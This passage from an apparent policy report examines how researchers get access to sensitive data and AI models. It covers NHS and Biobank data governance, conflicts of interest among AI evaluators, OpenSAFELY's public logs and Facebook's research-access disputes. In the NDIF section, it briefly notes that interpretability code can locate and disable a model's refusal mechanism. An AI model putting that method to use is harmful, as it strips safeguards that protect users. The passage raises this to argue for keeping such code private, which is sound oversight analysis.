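Parliament also passed the Care Act 2014, which allowed the Centre to release data only for health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. Insurance pricing does not fit easily under any of these purposes.

The news about the actuaries came days after NHS England had postponed care.data, its plan to pool family doctors' records, because of complaints that it had explained the plan badly. More than a million people opted out of sharing their records, and NHS England closed the programme in July 2016. The news gave people who were already suspicious a concrete example of what they feared, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the closure.

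### What UK Biobank had promised

UK Biobank holds health data and samples from half a million volunteers, who agreed to let approved researchers use them, including those at companies. In November 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had approved several projects by firms that serve the insurance industry. One firm was a start-up that wanted to give people predictive health scores. The newspaper pointed out that when UK Biobank was being set up, it had told the public that insurers would not get access.

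Biobank replied that it had kept its promise that insurers would never receive information about identifiable individuals. The firms had received only de-identified data, for health research that Biobank had judged to be in the public interest, and the volunteers had consented to such research.

This is a reasonable reading of the consent materials, but a volunteer could also reasonably have understood the early assurances as a promise about who would get the data, in any form. Biobank would have avoided most of the dispute if the consent form had listed the kinds of company that might apply. This is easier to see in hindsight, since some of these businesses did not exist when recruitment began in 2006.

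### How much support companies have

Ipsos MORI surveyed about 2,000 British adults for the Wellcome Trust's report *The One-Way Mirror* (2016) and found that 54% supported letting commercial organisations use health data for research, while about a quarter opposed it. Support rose to 61% when the question specified that the research would not happen otherwise. The survey is ten years old, and people's views of technology companies may have changed a lot since.

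The report's discussion groups help explain the numbers. Participants wanted to know what the public would gain, whether they could trust the company, whether the data were anonymous and what safeguards applied. They were most hostile to insurers and marketing firms.

*Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) reports on two citizens' juries in the north of England. The 36 jurors spent several days hearing evidence and questioning experts about planned and possible uses of health records. By the end, they tended to be more willing to share data with both public and private bodies, and many accepted commercial gain as long as the public also benefited. Few people will ever spend days on the subject, though, so a data holder can't count on the same reaction from those who read about a deal in a newspaper.

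### Conflicts on the panel

Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest, so members of the UK's Research Accreditation Panel must declare outside interests and, "where appropriate", step aside from a decision. Under the panel's terms, published by the UK Statistics Authority, its secretariat also considers conflicts when choosing which members review an application.

One independent member, Andrew Garrett, is an executive at ICON, a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers. If an ICON client applied for data, the secretariat could send the application to someone else. If it reached him anyway, he would be expected to step aside. He is still useful on the panel because he knows how companies use data, and few other members have worked for a company.

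The rule works less well for officials. A senior HMRC official responsible for sharing the tax authority's data also sits on the panel. If a project needs payroll records or might embarrass HMRC, his employer has a stake in the decision, but this is hardly an "outside" interest, since he represents a department that supplies data. From March 2026, the panel's terms limit members to five years, with a possible three more, but exempt anyone who sits on the panel because of their job. The best protection is that at least one independent member must take part in every decision.

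The terms leave "where appropriate" undefined and do not require the Authority to publish members' declarations. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose panels write guidelines for treating heart disease, have stricter rules. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a panel member's tie to a company counts as relevant even if the company only makes a competitor to the product under discussion. The member may join the discussion, so that the panel can use their knowledge, but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

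### Rivals, contractors and start-ups

Applicants for access to a frontier model's weights are often commercial, and the UK's "primary purpose" test would not deal with all of them.

The approval system for sensitive data works least well when the applicant is a rival. The Office for National Statistics has no competitors, so it loses nothing when an applicant learns from its records. A frontier AI developer has several, and one that studied its model's internals could do excellent safety research, publish all of it and still learn how to build a better product. Reviews by rivals have already been proposed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Some people thought this unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

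Contractors' purposes are easier to judge, but their candour is harder to judge because a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to keep the developer happy. A start-up may want to test its own product on the model. The UK test would suit start-ups fairly well, since a reviewer could ask whether the study would be worth doing if the product never sold.

Goodfire, which makes tools for interpretability research, is an example of a start-up in this position. In November 2026 it was named by OpenAI as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models from the inside. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will use its own platform to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot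 like contract work. An assessor whose main job is to help the company improve its training is in effect a supplier, and may find it awkward to report publicly that the training went wrong.

Goodfire also has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and may therefore partly own the company assessing OpenAI's models. *The Information*, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

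Mowshowitz takes the refusal as evidence of good motives and is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability. That reading seems fair, since a firm interested only in money could easily have gotten it. Bak-Coleman, who is much more critical of such arrangements, notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Goodfire's position exposes a gap in AEF-1, the main standard for independent evaluators, written by a group of twelve research organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 forbids the assessed company from controlling the evaluator. It requires a competitor's shares in the evaluator to be disclosed, but Bak-Coleman points out that no clause expressly forbids a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Such a competitor could want a harsh report, which would also mislead the public.

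### Anthropic and Accenture

The other problem is that the company under assessment often pays for the assessment. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to red-team its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

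Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it acknowledged that the system should not work this way. It would prefer the money to come from a pool or from government, but neither kind of fund exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators, so a company could not cut off an evaluator's income for publishing an unwelcome finding.

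The fee may matter less than the rest of the relationship. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year for a firm with annual revenue of around $70 billion. But Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude-based services, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, they would damage a product their own colleagues were selling.

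Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, lists criteria that include holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Accenture could plausibly meet both. It would fail the standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, published on the same day as the Accenture deal. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.

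Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It also says that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. These are fair reasons to start with an imperfect arrangement, but they don't explain why the evaluator had to be such a close business partner, particularly as Anthropic is also working with the nonprofits METR and SecureBio.

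### METR's money and friends

METR, which evaluates frontier models, says it takes no funding from the companies that build them, but it does accept free use of their models for research. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile essay written before METR's staff moved in, argues that this amounts to payment, because access to models is the main thing these companies sell and METR's share could be worth millions of dollars.

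The objection to METR's free access to models is weak when METR uses that access for testing, because nobody can test a model without using it, just as an accountant can't audit accounts without seeing them. The objection is stronger when METR uses the access for its other research, because a developer annoyed by a report could make that work much more expensive.

Gyges also describes indirect funding links between METR and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It funded the organisation from which METR split off, as well as a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits to having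 no proof. The donors do have an interest in Anthropic, but it is several steps removed from any particular finding.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees the same pattern across the whole Forum, with wealthy investors in AI companies funding the charities that fund the evaluators, and staff moving between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had set up the bodies that check for pollution. The analogy is a good way to judge how this looks to outsiders, but it proves nothing about any particular report.

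Public bodies also have this problem. In September 2026 the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after an investigation by Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies. Government funding would remove the conflicts created by private funding, but not necessarily those created by personal connections.

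The social ties are easier to document, because METR disclosed many of them itself. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well placed to judge what models can do.

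METR's policy includes a sensible test, in which staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test proved hard to apply in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, when one of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" on the AEF-1 checklist, which covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from disclosures about the process in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can therefore discount the report a little, but they cannot know whether the assessor softened anything.

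### The stricter standard for auditors

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment by the subject does not by itself make independence impossible. American regulators bar auditors from owning shares in a client, having a close business relationship with it or accepting a fee that depends on the result. They also bar clients from investing in their auditors.

Congress tightened the rules for auditors after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Since 2002 the law has banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor and set its pay, and the lead partner must change every five years. A member of the audit team must normally wait a year before taking a senior finance job with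 the client. A separate board inspects the auditors. Its budget comes mainly from fees on listed companies, which is close to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

Accenture would clearly fail these rules because of its joint business with Anthropic. Goodfire's case is less clear. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, the rules would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not from auditing a rival of Anthropic. The heart-guideline rule about competitors fits audits of a rival better.

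Accounting rules on conflicts of interest give a mixed result for METR. Gyges says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. The detailed rules mostly cover spouses, partners and close relatives, and other relationships fall under a general test of whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor impartial. The marriage that Curi reports would probably bar the investigator from further work on OpenAI, even if its timing kept the finished investigation within the rules.

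Full auditor rules would be hard to apply in a field this small. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and excluding everyone with friends or former colleagues at the large developers might leave too few people who understand the models. The rule on job talks would exclude far fewer people. It requires American accountants who discuss a job with a client to tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks are over. Under this rule, METR would have had to replace one assessor.

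## Can public logs do the work of prior approval?

Foresight had been running for about two years before GPs' representatives learned that anyone was using GP data to train an AI model. OpenSAFELY, the separate service for research on GP records, publishes a log of every analysis run on real patients' data. If the public can see everything researchers do, a data holder might not need to approve their projects first.

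The Bennett Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, built OpenSAFELY for urgent research during the Covid-19 emergency. NHS England is legally responsible for the service, which covers the GP records of more than 58 million patients, according to Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY*. The approved projects listed in OpenSAFELY's *Projects* are numbered up to 205, and Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) reports more than a hundred completed outputs from users at 30 organisations.

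### One study, from code to results

One of these projects examines how winter pressures affect general practice and whether they affect some patients more than others. Suppose a researcher on the team wants to know whether people in poorer areas see a GP less often in January.

She starts on her own computer, writing code that describes the data she needs. OpenSAFELY supplies dummy data, which are randomly generated records of patients who don't exist. She can use them to test whether her code works, but not to answer her research question.

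In OpenSAFELY, a researcher's code must reduce each patient to a single row. It can count each patient's GP visits in January, but it can't extract a list of every appointment with its date. According to the Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026), this makes researchers decide what they need and leaves a written definition of the dataset that others can review.

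She then puts the code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software, and submits it. OpenSAFELY runs it inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of GP record systems, so the records stay where they are.

OpenSAFELY's public *Logs* record that someone at the Bennett Institute ran code for the winter study at 08:48 on 16 June 2026. The entry lists the researcher's name, the project, the supplier whose system ran the code, the request number (26301) and the outcome, which was a successful run.

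The researcher can now look at summary tables and graphs inside the secure environment, if she has passed a course on handling sensitive data. At least two output checkers must clear any table she wants to take out for a paper. Separately, NHS England gives final approval for publication, according to OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST function*. She can keep her code private while she develops it, but she must make it public once she shares any results.

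She never sees an individual patient's record. The Bennett Institute (2025) says it doesn't trust the usual method of protecting patients by replacing their names with codes.

### What the log adds

Anyone can look up every run by a particular person, project or organisation. A reader who knows what NHS England approved can then check whether the work matches. If the winter team's code began to extract antidepressant prescriptions, a reader could ask how those prescriptions related to winter pressures.

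The code is a much more exact record than an application form. In March 2026 NHS England's Advisory Group for Data reviewed a University of Nottingham proposal to evaluate Pharmacy First, a scheme that lets pharmacists treat some common conditions. The application did not list exactly which data the team would use, and the group had difficulty judging whether the data would be sufficient (NHS England). The finished code would show exactly which data the team used, but only after the reviewers had made their decision.

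The log also includes failed runs, so a reader can see roughly how many attempts a team made. If a team ran hundreds of analyses and published one striking result, a reader would have reason to ask about the others. A high count would not prove selective reporting, since many runs only fix mistakes.

While a study is under way, though, outsiders may see little more than the project's summary, a name and a time. A team that never shares results might never have to make its code public, so abandoned studies are the hardest for outsiders to check.

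### NHS England still decides

OpenSAFELY has always combined its public log with prior approval. Its data access policy allows access to data only for projects that NHS England has approved, and only within each project's approved scope. During the pandemic, NHS England checked that every project supported research or planning in response to Covid-19. Research projects also needed ethical approval.

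In June 2025 the Health Secretary widened OpenSAFELY's purposes beyond Covid-19, in a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists four general purposes: research, clinical audit (checking care against standards), service evaluation and health surveillance. Projects for health policy, planning or public health need separate agreement from the health department, NHS England and the doctors' joint IT committee.

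NHS England did not relax approval when it widened the remit to non-Covid projects. It opened applications for these in February 2026, and evaluates the user first and then the project. The Bennett Institute checks that an application is complete and feasible. A Profession Advisory Group, with one representative each from the BMA and the RCGP, and the Advisory Group for Data then advise on it. NHS England makes the decision. The *Profession Advisory Group (PAG) Terms of Reference (ToR)* requires NHS England to publish the PAG's advice within a month.

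Each project also costs £25,000 a year. Only £1,431 of this is the application charge, and the rest covers use of the service, data supply and administration (NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* (2026)).

The GPs' representatives seem to have been fairly easy to satisfy. At a meeting in June 2026 they supported four applications and held back a fifth because information was missing, according to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026). One of the four was for a study of whether eligibility for the shingles vaccine reduces dementia, co-sponsored by GSK, which makes the vaccine. The representatives thought the public benefit was clear and praised the team for explaining it well. In August they supported four more applications.

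Under a proposed precedent for OpenSAFELY, NHS England could approve requests that meet set criteria without sending each one to the Advisory Group for Data or the executive responsible for data risks. The advisory group was broadly supportive in April 2026 (NHS England). Routine studies would need less review, but someone would still decide on each request before any code ran.

### What the citizens' juries supported

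In spring 2021 three citizens' juries considered three schemes the government had introduced during the pandemic for sharing health data. Each jury spent 36 hours over eight days hearing and discussing evidence. Between 87% and 100% of jurors were at least broadly supportive of each scheme, according to the University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing*.

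NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that 77% of jurors were very much in support of the decision to introduce OpenSAFELY, compared with only 38% for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store and Platform, NHS England's scheme for pooling data. Many jurors worried that some of the schemes were not transparent enough. Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024) observed the juries' small-group discussions and report in *The power and promise of transparency* that jurors often talked about transparency and trust.

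This is good evidence that people like OpenSAFELY's design once they understand it, but weaker evidence about logs, because the schemes differed in many other ways, including their purpose and where the data went. The jurors were judging a service that required approval for every project, so they did not endorse public logs as a substitute for approval.

### Could disclosure replace permission?

OpenSAFELY has always had prior approval, so its record cannot show what would happen without that approval. A service that relied on public logs instead would need people to read them, and it is unclear who reads OpenSAFELY's logs or whether anyone has ever found a breach through them.

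OpenSAFELY's *Event log* is long. If request numbers run in order, researchers had sent more than 26,000 requests by June 2026. One request can contain hundreds of jobs, and the log lists a University of Bristol request from September 2025 with 896. A reader must also understand both the code and the medicine to judge whether a run fits its purpose.

The most likely readers of public logs are people who already follow the subject. medConfidential, which searched years of advisers' minutes for mentions of Foresight, has a representative on OpenSAFELY's oversight group. In January 2026 the group recorded an action for the Bennett Institute to provide an overview of activity across the service (OpenSAFELY (2026)), so even people with a strong reason to monitor the service apparently wanted a summary.

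A public log might deter misuse even if few people read it. A researcher who knows that her name and code will stay online has a reason to keep to her approved purpose. This effect is hard to measure because deterred breaches leave no record.

Readers also need a stated purpose to compare with the code. The Advisory Group for Data declined for the time being to support a University of Manchester project on algorithms that identify pregnancies in health records, partly because its scope was open-ended. If NHS England had approved the project as written, almost any analysis of pregnancy might have fitted its scope, and even a careful reader of the log would have struggled to identify a breach. A service could, like All of Us, require a public statement of purpose without approving it, but someone would still have to notice when the statement was too vague to be useful.

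Approval can also do things that a log cannot, such as stopping a harmful study (like the lender's ranking of schools) before it produces a result.

Another purpose of prior approval is to improve the research. In August 2026 the GPs' representatives advised the London Borough of Camden on a study of end-of-life care (NHS England). They explained that GP practices no longer receive a payment for keeping a register of palliative care patients, so a missing entry might mean only that nobody had recorded the care. They also warned the team against treating dying patients as a burden on hospitals. A critic could have made both points after publication, but by then the council might have acted on the findings.

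Logs do little to expose gatekeeper bias, because they record what approved users did and leave out researchers NHS England turned away. The published minutes and advice are more useful for that.

A log by itself also does not let patients refuse the use of their records. To do that, they have to register an opt-out with their GP surgery, which keeps their GP records out of research and planning. OpenSAFELY has upheld these opt-outs for new projects since June 2023. A separate national data opt-out covers confidential records more widely, but the GPs' representatives noted that the rules for OpenSAFELY do not normally require it to be applied. The Advisory Group for Data has repeatedly asked NHS England to review this. The surgery's opt-out applies to research and planning in general, so a patient who objects to one study in the log cannot refuse that study alone.

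### What rivals can see

Publishing a study's purpose early could help a competitor copy the idea. OpenSAFELY limits this risk by letting researchers keep their code private until they share results. A competitor would also need approval and £25,000 to use the same data, so few are likely to copy an idea from the log and finish first.

Early disclosure can also prevent needless duplication, since a team that sees a similar study under way can choose another question or offer to collaborate. In June 2026 the GPs' representatives asked how NHS England was handling applications with overlapping research questions, and agreed to return to the subject in three months. Some overlap is useful, because a finding is more believable when two teams reach it separately.

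A company has more to lose from a public log, because the title of its project might reveal which disease it plans to work on, and competitors could use that information without applying for any data.

### Running experiments on a hosted AI model

The closest parallel in AI research is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service for studying large models. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the National Science Foundation backs it.

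*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a free software tool. The experiment might send the model a prompt, record the activations at one layer, replace some of them with other numbers, and see how the answer changes. NNsight turns these steps into instructions and sends them to NDIF, which runs them on a model it has already loaded and returns the results. Many researchers can share the same loaded model, which makes the work much cheaper. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes this as a way to probe and customise a large model "without taking custody of the weights".

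This is very similar to sending code to GP records. A researcher can test her experiment on a small model first, much as an OpenSAFELY user tests code on dummy data, though she may also learn something about the large model from the small one.

NDIF, however, gives researchers computing power they lack and has no secret weights to protect. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that NDIF hosts the largest open pretrained models, meaning those whose developers have released the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download these models and run the same experiments privately. It is unclear whether NDIF publishes any record of researchers' experiments, and it has much less reason to do so than OpenSAFELY.

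A frontier developer could offer a similar service for a closed model, but it would have to restrict what the service returns to keep the weights private. NNsight can give researchers a model's activations and even its weights.

Copying OpenSAFELY's rules would cause two further problems for interpretability research. The first is that researchers would have to work with dummy data, which the Bennett Institute says discourage them from changing their analysis midway. The institute regards such changes as a source of bias, but interpretability research depends on them. A researcher who notices a pattern that becomes active when a model seems to recognise a test might look at what triggers it, guess what it means, alter it and look again, dozens of times in an afternoon. The second problem is that summary tables would hide the details she is looking for.

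A developer could let a researcher see the activations and still log each run. OpenSAFELY hides records to protect patients, but activations from a prompt she wrote herself don't expose a patient. Software can write the log, so she would lose little time. However, people reading the log would face thousands of small experiments whose purpose changes from hour to hour. Comparing each one with an approved question would be impractical, so they could realistically check only which kinds of operation she had used.

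The second problem is that some of the code is dangerous. Code that counts GP appointments is harmless, but code that finds and switches off the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests could help someone do the same to a model whose weights are public. If researchers had to publish such code once they shared results, as OpenSAFELY requires, they would spread the method that their research was meant to guard against.

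The developer could publish the researcher's name, the time and a general description, and keep the code private. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the code, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file, so that an investigator could later confirm which code ran. Outsiders would know that an experiment took place, but they would have to trust whoever was allowed to read the code to judge whether it matched the approved purpose.

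## What happens when a developer chooses who may study it?

A developer that ran a service like NDIF for its own closed model would decide who could use it, and many of the users would be looking for faults in its product. Social media companies have been in this position for years. They hold the records that could show whether their products distort elections or harm teenagers, and they have tried several ways of giving outsiders access.

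### Social Science One

Social Science One began in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily agreed with Facebook that outsiders would choose the research. Charitable foundations paid for the research. A commission of academics set the topics, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, organised peer review of proposals. Facebook gave up any right to approve papers before publication. A year later the scheme announced its first awards, to more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions.

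This dealt with gatekeeper bias about as well as any arrangement could, but the researchers then had to wait for data. Facebook said privacy law prevented it from releasing what it had promised, and it spent more than a year working out how to add enough statistical noise to hide individual users. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw if the data did not arrive by the end of September. The main dataset, covering about 38 million web links shared on Facebook, came out in February 2020.

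The file was also wrong. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that its figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook had left out about half of its American users because it could not infer their political leanings. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Nothing suggests that it did this on purpose, but researchers had worked with the file for more than a year and could not inspect the records behind it. Although an independent committee had chosen the researchers, Facebook still decided what they saw and when.

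### Accounts and tools that Facebook could withdraw

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, collected their own data instead. In 2020 their project, the Ad Observatory, offered volunteers a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook already published a library of political adverts that left out much of the detail about whom advertisers had targeted.

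That October, Facebook told the team to shut down the extension and delete the data. The researchers carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. This also cut them off from the advert library's data feed and from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool they used to study misinformation.

Facebook said the extension had collected information about people who never installed it, and that the company was enforcing the privacy programme required by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. The researchers answered that those people were advertisers, whose names already appeared on public adverts. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

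Facebook's worry about privacy had some basis, since Cambridge Analytica's data had also come through an academic's app. But Facebook both accused the people studying it and ruled on the accusation, and the researchers had nobody to appeal to.

CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading fastest. In the summer of 2020 a *New York Times* reporter began using it to publish daily lists of the most popular links, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Some Facebook executives thought the lists misrepresented what most users saw. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and many other organisations had asked Meta to wait until January 2025.

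Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, had better data, including how many people had viewed a post. View counts were an improvement, because popular links are not always widely seen. But researchers have to apply for the new library, and Meta limited it to academic and nonprofit work, so most commercial newsrooms lost access.

### Independence by permission

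Meta worked with outside academics on a set of studies of the 2020 US election. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 other academics to work with the company's researchers. The team ran experiments on consenting users. Some stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a time, some saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm, some saw no reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023 and found little effect on political attitudes.

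In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, listed the safeguards: Meta did not pay the outside academics, it had no authority to restrict their findings, and the team had registered its hypotheses in advance. Meta did pay for the research itself.

The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 people. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the work was trustworthy and that the academics could not have done it without Meta's cooperation. The academics controlled the research design and the wording of the papers. Yet Wagner concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because it had "independence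 by permission".

Wagner's reasons were mostly about what the academics could not do or know. Meta could refuse anything on privacy or legal grounds. It would not let the academics design and test new changes to the platform. They could read the code and watch Meta's staff run it, but never held the raw data on individual users. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information nobody had asked for.

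In one such case, an academic team asked for data on who followed whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data, since a different paper in the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the academics said Meta had supplied nearly all the data the academics requested. Both accounts can be true, because a count of granted requests leaves out data that researchers did not know they could request.

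Meta's staff also proposed finishing the feed experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. Headlines in July 2023 then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner noted that experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, so the staff may have had innocent reasons for the order.

Clegg wrote that the results added to evidence that the platforms' key features "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* and some of the academics objected to his reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics therefore kept control of their papers, but they could not stop Meta from describing them as it liked.

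In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues disputed the experiment itself. They wrote in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, while the experiment with the time-ordered feed was running. They calculated that this cut misinformation's share of users' news views by at least 24%. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm does little to spread misinformation.

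Facebook had said publicly in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps of this kind, and it had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election. The criticism does not show that Facebook tried to influence the study. But the company could change what was being studied in the middle of an experiment, for good reasons or bad. An AI developer could do the same by updating a model while outsiders were testing it.

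### Access by law

The EU has tried to take the choice of who may study them away from the companies. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data, including unpublished data, from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for this access came into force on 29 October 2025.

The regulator that supervises a platform, based in the country where the platform has its European base, vets the researchers. For most of the large American companies and TikTok, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher elsewhere can apply through her own country's regulator, which can give an initial opinion, but the Irish regulator decides.

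The researcher's question must concern what the Act calls systemic risks in the EU, or whether a platform's measures against them work. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that she needs the data and can protect it, and commit to publishing her results free of charge. This public-interest test is narrower than the UK's, but a study designed to embarrass a platform would easily pass it.

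The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it agrees, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform may do so only if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. A platform cannot object that a question is biased or unimportant, although the trade secrets ground could still apply to many requests.

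The rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. Such an overview would have helped the academics in the election project, who depended on asking the right question.

A researcher who applied on the first day could hardly have received data before the spring of 2026. Early enforcement concerned a simpler duty in the same article, to give researchers access to data that are already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had improved its tools. TikTok said it supported transparency but that the Commission's demands conflicted with EU privacy law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Both actions came more than two years after the duty first applied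 to the largest platforms.

The Act covers platforms and search engines, so it gives nobody a general right to examine an AI model.

### What AI developers offer researchers

Without such a right, researchers rely on the developers' own programmes. Lavinda, the chemist whose university never gave her a substantive answer, reviewed 15 routes to AI access for academics and nonprofits as they stood on 19 September 2026. She excluded five because three had closed to applications and two offered general cloud credits with no explicit link to AI.

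Six of the remaining ten belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic. The other four were a US government pilot that allocates computing time and schemes at the University of Toronto, Stanford and a group of Connecticut institutions. None of the ten listed access to model weights as what it offered. The University of Toronto, not Anthropic, runs the awards of credits for Anthropic's models, so a developer can evidently let someone else choose the researchers when the stakes are this low.

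Across the ten programmes, Lavinda found three hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, fewer than she had expected. Five programmes accepted only certain kinds of institution, and six did not state how long access would last. Eight or nine, depending on the coding pass, did not make clear that a researcher who received an award could begin their intended work without further action by their institution. The two passes often disagreed about particular programmes, so this last figure is a general impression rather than an exact count.

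Her coding did not cover whether the company could see or block a paper. The commercial programmes publish no rules on publication, so researchers who plan to expose a fault cannot tell beforehand what would happen. They may be free to publish, but they would be relying on a company's goodwill.

Credits also leave the provider in control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a charity's grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly hers, because the provider can withdraw them. They consider testers independent only if the testers can also choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the tests later.

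### Testing without an invitation

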